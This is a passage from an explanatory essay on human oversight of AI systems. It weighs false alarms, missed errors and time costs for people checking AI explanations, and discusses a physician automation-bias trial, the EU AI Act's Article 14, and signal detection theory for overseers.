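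In 1,000 explanations with 20 omissions, the list of error types would produce about 16 true alarms and 196 false ones. The targeted instruction would produce 18 true and 490 false. Each additional catch would bring more than 130 additional false alarms, so the targeted instruction would be worthwhile only if a missed omission were extremely harmful or a person could dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

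*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each patient, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

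This is encouraging, but a traffic light gives a verdict without telling people what to check. Physicians may have deferred to the three models instead of the one. The experiment also changed two things at once, so the benchmark figure could have produced part of the gain. A better test would compare the light with a written objection and include cases where the checkers wrongly reject good advice.

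### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives people this safeguarding role by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Better together*, a legal analysis of the Act, explains that this oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that overseers must be able to understand and respond to anomalies in a system's output. High average accuracy would be weak evidence that they can.

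EDPS (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. It also examines the assumption that explainable AI improves oversight. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, argues that the AI Act assumes human oversight is effective when it should require proof.

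Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, offer a way to define what such a test should measure. They call oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. In their account, overseers must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs and then intervene successfully. They describe detection using signal detection theory, the framework behind *d*′ and *c*.

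The theory also shows how costs should affect an overseer's readiness to object. An objection is worthwhile when the evidence of an error is strong enough, which means when

(likelihood of this evidence if the AI is wrong) / (likelihood if it is right) > [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × (*W*/*M*).

Suppose an AI is wrong 2 percent of the time. If missing a failure and rejecting a correct answer are equally bad, an overseer should object only when the evidence is more than 49 times likelier if the AI is wrong than if it is right. If missing a failure is 49 times as bad, the evidence only has to point slightly towards an error. Overseers who aren't told how bad each mistake is may reasonably aim for accuracy and let most failures through, a problem that no AI explanation can fix.

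Overseers need to correct the AI's failures as well as detect them. If they notice 12 of 20 failures but choose the right alternative in only half of those cases, they correct six. Tests of oversight should therefore record the share of failures that people detect, the share they correct, and the number of good outputs they block. Unfairness is harder to test because the rejection of one job application may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions.

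### When false alarms and delay cost more

Checking takes time even when nobody rejects anything wrongly. Suppose explanation B takes 30 seconds longer to read than A, which adds 500 minutes over 1,000 films. If each of the 15 wrongful rejections leads only to a 20-minute second opinion, they add another 300 minutes. B then prevents ten missed failures for 800 minutes of extra work, so it is worthwhile only if a missed failure does at least as much harm as losing 80 minutes of work. That is four times the harm of a wrongful rejection, compared with 1.5 times when reading time is ignored.

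The extra time needed to catch an AI's failure is trivial compared with the harm of a missed cancer, but it isn't justified for an AI that sorts holiday photographs or one whose mistakes a later check will catch anyway. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when a surgeon is waiting mid-operation for a pathologist to determine whether a growth is malignant. Wrongly rejecting the AI's advice may do more harm than missing a failure, for example if a physician overrules correct advice against surgery and the patient has a needless operation.

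The choice may be avoidable if the AI's failures are concentrated in cases that staff can recognise in advance. Suppose ten of its 20 errors fall among 100 films from bedside machines, and physicians see B for those films and A for the rest. If they catch errors and wrongly reject correct answers at the same rates as before, they catch seven errors and wrongly reject one or two correct answers. Accuracy is then about 98.6 percent, higher than with either explanation alone, and the extra reading takes 50 minutes.
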